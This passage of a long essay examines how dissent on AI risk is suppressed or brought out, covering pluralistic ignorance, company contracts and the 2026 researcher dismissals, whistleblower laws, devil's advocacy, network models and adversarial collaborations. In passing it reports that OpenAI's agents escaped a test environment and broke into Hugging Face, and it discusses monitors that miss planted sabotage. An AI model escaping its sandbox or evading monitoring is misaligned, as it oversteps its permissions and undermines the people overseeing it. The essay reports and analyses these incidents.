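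### Did most people secretly agree?

When people finally discuss a taboo subject and many turn out to agree, they may or may not have agreed beforehand. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most members of a group privately hold a view but each thinks it is rare. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student was. Pluralistic ignorance can contribute to a spiral of silence, but people can misjudge how common their view is without being afraid to express it.

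To show that pluralistic ignorance existed, researchers would need to know both what people thought and what they believed their colleagues thought. Suppose that in 2022 an institute had 100 staff, who guessed on average that 20 of them wanted to slow AI down. If 60 actually wanted to, that was pluralistic ignorance. If 20 did, the staff had guessed correctly, and any later increase in support came from people changing their minds. Nobody seems to have asked people about both at the time.

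There were some signs in 2026 that people had not known how many others shared their views. Mowshowitz took the July letter as strong evidence that support was greater than people had thought, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic partly because of it. Staff at Google and OpenAI had tried to address the same problem in an earlier letter about military AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they wrote that the government's attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

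Grace's account of 2022 fits less well with the idea that people already agreed but kept quiet. People moved towards her view as she argued with them, which suggests that she was mostly changing their minds. Some signatories of the 2026 letter also say their own views changed. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish it was easier to find big improvements in training, and now rather wishes it was harder. There was also new evidence, since OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face.

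In 2022, many people in the field probably had no considered view on slowing AI, because the quasi-taboo had discouraged them from forming one. An anonymous survey would have missed this, because it would have recorded their first reaction, usually "of course not". Pluralistic ignorance better fits the members of Congress who, according to Soares, praised his book in private but wouldn't endorse it publicly. They did have a view, and each of them may not have known how many colleagues were doing the same.

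## What can safety researchers inside AI companies say?

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI have signed contracts that limit what they can say about it. Even those who want to speak and expect a fair hearing may keep quiet because their contract forbids it or because they aren't sure whether it does.

### Contracts, equity and review

A confidentiality agreement prohibits employees from revealing private information, such as training methods or unreleased results. A non-disparagement clause prohibits them from criticising the company, even if what they say is true and already public. Suppose a researcher finds that her company's monitoring system misses 30% of planted sabotage, and the company releases the model anyway. The confidentiality agreement stops her from publishing the 30% figure, and the non-disparagement clause stops her from calling the release reckless, even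 without giving details.

Companies have good reasons for confidentiality, since a competitor could copy a training method and a criminal could use a list of weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Non-disparagement clauses are much harder to justify on safety grounds.

AI companies also pay staff partly in shares or options that "vest", or come to belong to the employee, over several years. People who leave early normally lose whatever hasn't vested. A company that can also cancel vested shares can discourage former employees from criticizing it long after they leave, and it rarely has to cancel any to do so. If someone with $2 million in vested shares sees a 1% chance of losing them all over a critical blog post, the post has an expected cost of $20,000.

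In publication review, managers check a paper before staff may publish it. They look for trade secrets and mistakes, but they can also hold back a result because it is embarrassing. The best-known dispute was about AI ethics. In 2020 Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said that the paper ignored relevant research and didn't meet the company's bar. Gebru set conditions for complying, and Google told her that it accepted her resignation, but she says Google fired her. An academic conference accepted the paper after peer review, so some outside experts thought it good enough, but that doesn't show why Google's reviewers objected.

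The former OpenAI researcher who described "a much, much lower bar" for good news about AI was making the same complaint about a different company. Outsiders can rarely check such complaints, because companies don't publish the papers they turn down. (LessWrong does list the posts it rejects.)

### What changed after 2024

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo resigned as a researcher at OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity.

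That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

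Anthropic had used such clauses too, and a LessWrong thread led it to disclose and drop them. After Habryka raised the matter there, co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that Anthropic had routinely put them in severance agreements and some contracts outside the US. He said the company had never tied them to vested equity, was now removing them, and wouldn't enforce them against anyone with safety concerns.

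Neither company gave up confidentiality agreements or its power to dismiss people, and the disputes of 2026 were mostly about those.

### A resignation at Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the early stages of model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

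In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) summarises Coxon's argument that the companies' safety work is inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. Coxon argues that researchers see the danger but carry on because they think a rival would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

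Two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had defended counting arguments on LessWrong. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that one was not clearly on track. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, even Amodei, the chief executive, agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but published a plan to keep building.

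Senior staff at Anthropic can say alarming things under their own names, and Hubinger's remark about the missing plan was real criticism of his employer. But the company's leaders have said for years that AI could be catastrophic, so an employee who says the same isn't dissenting. A better test would be whether a junior employee could write that a particular safety report was wrong, or that the bosses exaggerate the danger. Coxon's case includes neither, and he made his most serious charge, that the company was behaving irresponsibly, as he left.

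Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. Losing unvested options is an ordinary consequence of quitting, not a punishment, but it gives people a reason to delay both leaving and speaking. Someone with the same worries and a large mortgage might have waited until November. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that by 5 October he was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing on AI.

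### Three dismissals at OpenAI

About three weeks after Coxon resigned, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in.

After firing three safety researchers, OpenAI wrote that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*). It denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company also cited a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals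 with METR or Hugging Face.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and each of them added an explanation on X:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it.
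- Wang said the reason she got was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter states that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

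They also denied leaking a story to The Information about a less monitorable type of model.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and gave information handling as the reason. OpenAI has published no evidence of the violations, and the researchers have published no evidence that it wanted to punish safety work. Both accounts could be partly true, since Korbak might have told METR something that a rule prohibited while believing that his job required it.

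The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treats employees who share information just as carelessly for other reasons, such as impressing an investor or recruiting a friend. The researchers' account becomes more plausible if these employees usually get a warning, and OpenAI's becomes more plausible if they usually lose their jobs too. An outside auditor could make this comparison without publishing anyone's personnel file.

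Korbak and colleagues were most concerned about the effect on those who remained, writing that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". This could be true even if the dismissals were fair, because staff who don't know which rule the three broke will avoid anything similar. Morrison and Milliken describe a similar effect when a dissenter misses a promotion. But the three dismissed people are not neutral witnesses to their former colleagues' feelings, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff.

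An earlier case that year was also ambiguous. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections.

### Google's lifetime clause

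Many Google DeepMind contracts contain a non-disparagement clause with no end date. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a November 2026 Washington Post report that dozens of staff had joined an internal discussion group about the clause, which some compared to Orwell's *1984*. Staff were petitioning managers to remove it. Google replied that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and didn't plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which draws on the same report, adds that Google had started leaving the clause out of new contracts but hadn't changed the old ones.

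One anonymous employee said that if the clause isn't enforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". A more mundane explanation is that lawyers copied a standard clause into every contract. Whatever the motive, a promise not to sue offers less protection than a changed contract, because a later executive could go back on it. The promise also doesn't help current employees, who are more likely to worry about losing their jobs than about being sued.

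Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, publicly criticised Google before she knew about this promise. She resigned in October over the company's military and Israeli government contracts, not AI risk, but the same clause would bind colleagues whether they feared extinction or thought such fears were hype. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she said she had been ready to lose her job, but "being sued by Google is different".

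A norm about tone also limited what Liguori could say. By her account, a senior manager refused to let her team discuss one of the contracts in a meeting. She then shared news articles in internal channels, and the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against "aggressive language". That word was itself the claim, so she could not make the same point more politely, as critics usually can.

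### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws in the US mostly protect people who report illegal activity. A company can build a dangerous AI model without breaking any law, and the signatories of the 2024 letter complained about this gap.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It forbids large AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53, to the authorities or to a manager who can deal with it. But a danger counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone like Coxon, who trained models, might not qualify. It also doesn't protect posts on LessWrong.

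The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who had foreseen that an OpenAI model would escape its test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee for warning the government, but the bill probably would have. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with protection extended to contractors. Congress had passed neither version by late August.

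Another proposal, a bipartisan House draft, would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on its final wording, it could weaken SB 53's rules on retaliation.

DeepMind's London staff have somewhat broader protection. British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure can be about a danger to someone's health or safety as well as a crime. The conditions for protection are stricter for telling the public than for telling an employer or regulator.

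| | Danger must be | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Catastrophic | Covers few employees, and no public statements |
| **Federal bill** | "Substantial and specific" | Not law as of August 2026 |
| **British law** | To anyone's health or safety | Going public is protected only under strict conditions |

These laws protect employees who report a danger, but not those who want to show that their company exaggerates how powerful and frightening its models are, unless the exaggeration is itself illegal, for instance because it misleads investors. Even an employee who is covered has to show that her employer punished her for the report rather than for something else, which the OpenAI cases suggest would be hard.

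### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can also let outsiders see what their staff are not allowed to publish. OpenAI did this when it asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR released a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that they feared OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to back out of this promise or to end its work with METR. They also asked the company to state clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations.

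An evaluator who works inside an AI company may not be free to publish everything they find. They will see trade secrets, so the company has good reason to review their reports before publication. Whoever decides what to redact then controls much of what the public learns.

Suppose an outside evaluator, rather than an employee, finds that the monitoring system misses 30% of planted sabotage and concludes that the model isn't ready for release. The company could reasonably remove the list of tricks that worked, since it would help an attacker. But readers have to take the conclusion on trust if the company can also remove the 30% figure, and if it can remove the conclusion too, the evaluator is no freer to speak than the employee was. A sensible rule would let the company cut dangerous details but never the conclusion, and would require each report to state how much the company cut and whether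 the evaluator thought the cuts were justified.

Evaluators need the company's goodwill to keep their access, much as researchers need their funders' goodwill. They also depend on employees to tell them where to look. If staff conclude from Korbak's dismissal that talking frankly to METR is dangerous, evaluators could have all the access they were promised and still miss the most important problem.

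### How company limits reach the forums

Company employees take part in many forum arguments about alignment, and in some of them confidentiality hardly limits what they can say. Hubinger could debate the counting argument with Belrose and Pope without revealing anything about Anthropic's models, because the debate was about simplicity and probability. But an argument about whether the newest models hide their reasoning, or how well a safety method works on them, depends on results that employees may not be free to share.

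Selective publication can mislead a forum even if its members are honest, its moderators remove nothing and its voters reward the best posts. Suppose a company tests a safety method ten times, and it works in five tests and fails in five. Reviewers approve four of the successes for publication but only one of the failures. Forum members see four successes and one failure, and reasonably conclude that the method works 80% of the time instead of 50%. If a company preferred to publish frightening results, it would mislead the forum in the opposite direction, and sceptics suspect this is happening when companies advertise how dangerous their models are.

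An employee who knows about the failures has few good options. She can say nothing, or write "I think this is too optimistic, but I can't explain why". On a forum where claims need evidence, readers should give that comment little weight, though those who know where she works may give it a lot. If she posts under a pseudonym, readers have no reason to believe she has inside knowledge, and any detail that proved it might identify her.

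If employees at an AI company deny false rumours about an unreleased model, readers will assume that the rumours they don't deny are true. A careful employee therefore has to ignore all such rumours, even false ones she could easily correct. When nobody from a company disputes a claim about it on LessWrong, that is very weak evidence that the claim is right.

People who leave can speak more freely, but their confidentiality agreements usually continue, and their knowledge goes out of date within months. Researchers could estimate how much speech the limits suppress by comparing what people write about their employer in the year before and the year after they leave. A sudden rise in criticism would suggest that they had been holding back, but it could also mean that they left because they had become more critical. Researchers would therefore need to ask them when they first held each opinion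 and what kept them from posting it.

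## Which practices bring out useful dissent?

People who are free to speak may still not disagree with one another. Some groups therefore try to produce disagreement by assigning someone to object, paying critics, or having opponents talk for weeks. These practices have produced a lot of writing, but examples of grants, forecasts or plans changing as a result are harder to find.

### Pretended and sincere dissent

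The easiest remedy is a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the plan the group favours. Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on this in a 1990 meta-analysis and, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that earlier research also supported dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a full rival plan from opposite assumptions and the group debates both. Groups that used either technique did better than groups that got an expert's advice without any conflict.

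The comparison groups in that research heard no challenge, so the results don't show how an assigned critic compares with a real one. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues made that comparison in experiments published in 2001. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of them. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and read arguments from three other people, which the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third, "person B", either agreed too or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that B really held this view, while others believed that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers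 separated original ideas from repetitions of what the participants had read.

Participants who faced the devil's advocate mainly thought of more support for the view they already held. The second experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, and sincere dissent again worked better than a devil's advocate, whether the advocate was known to disagree with the assigned position, was known to agree with it, or had an unknown opinion. According to Varol (2018), a popular account, groups with an appointed devil's advocate were hardly more original than groups with no dissenter. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending, and that a sincere challenge frees others to think for themselves even when the challenger is wrong.

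Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings are compatible. A devil's advocate may improve a judgement compared with hearing no objection, but still be a poor substitute for someone who actually disagrees. Schwenk and Nemeth also measured different outcomes, and people can have more ideas without making a better decision.

Nemeth's experiments did not test one advantage of assigning a devil's advocate, because her participants had no careers at stake. A junior researcher who is afraid to criticise a funder's favourite project could state her real doubts if her institute had told her to find fault with it. The institute would get sincere dissent, and she could say she was only doing her job. This would work better if the role rotated instead of going to volunteers, because volunteering could reveal her opinion.

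A group can also include people who already disagree. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 study by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in which teams made better decisions when their members had preferred different options before they met. Such disagreement may also help with hidden profiles, because people who favour different options have reason to mention different facts. To test its safety plan, an institute could invite one researcher who expects the plan to fail and another who thinks the danger is too small to need it.

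### One forum or several groups?

Inviting dissenters assumes that some still exist. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how a community of honest researchers could lose them all by sharing its results too well. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used a computer simulation that works like this:

1. Researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse.
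2. Each researcher uses whichever method she currently thinks is better, and records how often it works.
3. She sees her own results and those of the people she is connected to, and updates her confidence in the new method by the rules of probability.
4. Everyone chooses again, and the cycle repeats.

People learn nothing about the new method by using the old one. If everyone loses confidence in the new method at the same time, nobody tests it again, and the community never discovers its mistake.

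Suppose an old method works 50% of the time and a new one works 60% of the time, but researchers know only that the new one's rate is either 60% or 40%. Four of them, Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan, each start out 60% confident that the new method is better, so each tries it on ten cases. They are unlucky and get 3, 4, 5 and 6 successes. Each success multiplies the odds that the new method is better by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and each failure divides them by 1.5.

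| Who shares results | Successes | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 18 of 40 | 23% |
| Only Ann and Ben | 7 of 20 | 12% |
| Only Cara and Dan | 11 of 20 | 77% |

If all four share their results, they go back to the old method for good. If they work as two separate pairs, Ann and Ben give up on the new method, but Cara and Dan continue and will probably collect enough evidence to persuade the other two to return to it when the pairs eventually share results.

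With these numbers, four connected researchers have about a 7% chance of all abandoning the better method after the first round, while the chance that two separate pairs both abandon it is under 2%. But there is a 24% chance that at least one pair abandons it, and that pair will then use the worse method until it hears from the other. Zollman found the same trade-off in his simulations, where communities that shared less were more reliable in some situations but slower.

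*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) reran such models with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit of sharing less often disappeared. Sharing less helps only when the problem is hard because there are few researchers, few tests, or two methods that perform almost equally well. If Ann and her colleagues each ran 100 tests instead of ten, four connected researchers would abandon the better method after the first round less than once in 10,000 tries, so splitting them up would delay progress for almost no gain.

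LessWrong is close to the fully connected group, since everything on the Alignment Forum also appears there. Some alignment questions look like Zollman's hard cases, because few people work on them and decisive tests are rare. But a community usually can't tell whether it is in a hard case, and much of the forums' debate is about arguments that nobody has tested. The model is therefore a weak reason to break up a central forum, particularly for people who think they have only a few years.

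The need for some variety is better supported. In several versions of the model, a community does better if it keeps trying different approaches for a while before settling on one. Zollman later found that stubborn researchers can also provide this variety, though a community that is stubborn and also communicates poorly may never agree. The community could keep its shared forum and still pay a few people to work on an approach that most others have dropped. Separate institutes won't provide much variety if they all depend on one funder, because the work at all of them can end if that funder loses interest. Separation is also less useful when AI companies hide their failures, since the benefit in the model comes from groups comparing results later.

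### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most thorough attempt to bring the two sides of the AI risk debate together, an adversarial collaboration described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024). In an adversarial collaboration, opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

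The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. For eight weeks in April and May 2023 they argued on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when a discussion became combative. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

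| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small fall in the concerned group's estimates owed little to the sceptics. Six members lowered their estimates, three of them because, they said, politicians and the public had started taking AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One mentioned a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Another now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and the sixth gave no reason.

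Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's EA Forum summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, which was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

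The groups also agreed about more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. For a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, such as a halving of the population or widespread misery caused by AI, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

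These differences came from the groups' starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others.

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Sceptics said real demonstrations would move them more than theory. The Hugging Face break-in may not meet the exact terms of the METR question, but the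 institute could ask the same people whether it changed their minds.

Readers of the summary discussed why the concerned group relied on longer arguments. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can say that nothing like it ever has. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that a long, complicated argument probably isn't strong enough if it fails to persuade smart people with good track records. The same reader thought AI safety people had more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. The project was also somewhat lopsided, because the sceptics had to read material on why AI is dangerous and could question risk experts in three extra sessions. They spent a median of 80 hours on it, compared with 31 for the concerned group. It was therefore a better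 test of whether arguments for danger persuade sceptics than of whether sceptical arguments persuade the concerned group.

An earlier and larger tournament had much the same outcome. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either side, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Later events haven't shown whom to trust, either. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. Both groups could be badly wrong about AI. Superforecasters expected it to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected 2030, but AI systems reached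 the gold-medal standard in 2025.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to change more minds. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the responses were that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% that there was no change, and 41% that it was complicated. One respondent said the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition held. Scientists who run an experiment together get new evidence, whereas the participants in the AI project mostly had existing arguments. The project produced a much clearer account of the disagreement but changed forecasts very little.

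### Prizes, dialogues and second looks

Prizes can reward critics for work that usually earns them little. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 to six essays in a contest about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Most of the winners argued that progress would be slower or the danger smaller than many people in the field expected. One of the two first prizes went to Quintin Pope, who later helped write the attack on counting arguments, for arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI to suddenly outgrow its alignment. The other went to three writers who argued that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected AI to transform the world soon.

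The contest shows that the field's largest funder was willing to pay for dissent, which counts against the idea that it punishes all disagreement. It doesn't show that the essays affected any grants. The funder doubled its spending on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding between 2024 and 2025, though that would be reasonable even if the essays had persuaded its staff that the risk was several times smaller. GiveWell is a clearer success, because a criticism led the charity evaluator to change how it makes the cost-effectiveness estimates behind its recommendations. A funder that runs another contest could promise to publish, six months later, a list of the grants or estimates that the winning entries had changed, even if the list is empty.

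Published dialogues make it harder to ignore an objection, because readers can see which points went unanswered. They are most useful when they end in a prediction. After a series of published conversations in late 2021, Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. When AI succeeded, a neutral reader should therefore have at least doubled the odds they gave Yudkowsky's picture of AI progress over Christiano's (0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2). The result is much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, on which the two also disagree.

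Spoken debates also sometimes change a participant's mind. In the podcast episode *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, student Liam Robins raised his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 3% to 8%. The host called this one of the biggest changes ever seen on the show, which suggests that most guests change their views little.

LessWrong's yearly review lets members reassess old posts. Each winter, they nominate posts from the previous year, review them, and vote for or against each one to choose the best fifty. By then the posts are no longer news, and some of their predictions have come true or failed. One candidate this year is *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), which Evan Hubinger adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic. It had 416 points, but traders in a prediction market linked from the post put its chance of making the top fifty at only 25%,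 so they didn't think its early popularity would guarantee it a place.

The review has led some people to change their assessments, including the member who cut their vote on the counting-argument essay from +9 to +1. But it does little for dissent that nobody noticed, because people can only nominate posts they remember. LessWrong could add twenty randomly chosen, low-scoring critical posts to each review and pay people on both sides of the AI risk debate to reread them. If several turned out to be good, that would also be evidence about how well the original voting had worked.

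### A journal that wants refutations

Forum reviews are voluntary, whereas the Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early. When it opened to all submissions on 22 October 2026, its website listed four papers under review and none published, and it had found three of the nine reviewers it needed. It hasn't yet shown that it can correct mistakes.

The Alignment Journal's rules should help some critics. The journal asks for refutations, counterexamples, and attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a reason the author can explain. Authors must mention serious objections prominently, for instance in the abstract. Each accepted paper will also come with a summary in which its reviewers explain whom it is for and what its weaknesses are. Readers could then see objections next to the paper that they would never find deep in a comment thread. One of the first four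 submissions examines the limitations of more than twenty proposed ways to control superintelligent AI.

Other critics will have to publish elsewhere, because the journal is unlikely to review work on governance or the social effects of AI. That leaves out arguments like those of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan about slow-moving institutions. When the project began, one of its founders said that it didn't yet plan to support replications of experiments either, although repeating an experiment is one of the best ways to expose a false result. The founders had sensible reasons for these limits: they wanted a narrow scope at first, and they can only review subjects for which they have a good editor. But because of the limits, sceptics can't treat a rejection, or a lack of sceptical papers, as a judgement on scepticism in general.

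The journal also gets some of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth. The journal's senior editors control decisions about papers, and an adviser who agrees to act as ombudsman can hear complaints against them. A good early test will be how the editors handle a refutation of a board member's work.

### What anonymity can and can't do

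Reviewers for the Alignment Journal are anonymous while they assess a paper, but the journal names them by default if it accepts the paper. Naming reviewers gives them credit and a reason to do careful work, but it may also make a junior reviewer gentler with a famous author. Reviewers know who wrote the paper because authors have to post a signed preprint first.

Anonymity does little harm when readers can check the criticism themselves. If an unnamed commenter points out that 12 of a paper's 30 test tasks were also in its training data, anybody with the data can confirm it, and the author can rerun the test. Anonymity does much more harm when readers have to rely on the critic's word. An unnamed commenter's claim that a funder rejected them for criticising it may be true, but readers can't tell whether the commenter ever applied, and five such complaints could come from one person with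 five accounts. This is one reason the quarrel over anonymous accounts on the EA Forum was so hard to settle.

The accused also needs details to answer a complaint, and these can identify the critic. Suppose a fund rejected 12 applicants last spring, and only two of them had publicly criticised it. If one of the two complains anonymously, the fund has a 50% chance of guessing which. If she adds that her project was about interpretability, it may know for certain. If she leaves out all the details, the fund can't explain its decision even if it had a good reason.

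A trusted intermediary could help with both problems. Applicants would give their names and emails to someone outside the fund, who would check that they were real and wait until, say, three people had made similar complaints. The intermediary could then look at the fund's records for all 12 rejections and publish a conclusion without identifying anyone. The applicant who said a senior figure had refused to support their project because of their opinions could have used such a system. The intermediary's income couldn't depend on the fund, and such a person might be hard to find in a field with so few funders.

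Anonymous channels do much less for people who stay silent because they think nobody will listen. To encourage them, an institute could publish every anonymous objection it receives, except for details that would endanger someone, along with a reply and a note of anything it changed. Employees who saw objections change a few plans would have a reason to send in their own. If they saw many replies and no changes, they would have evidence that objecting has little effect.
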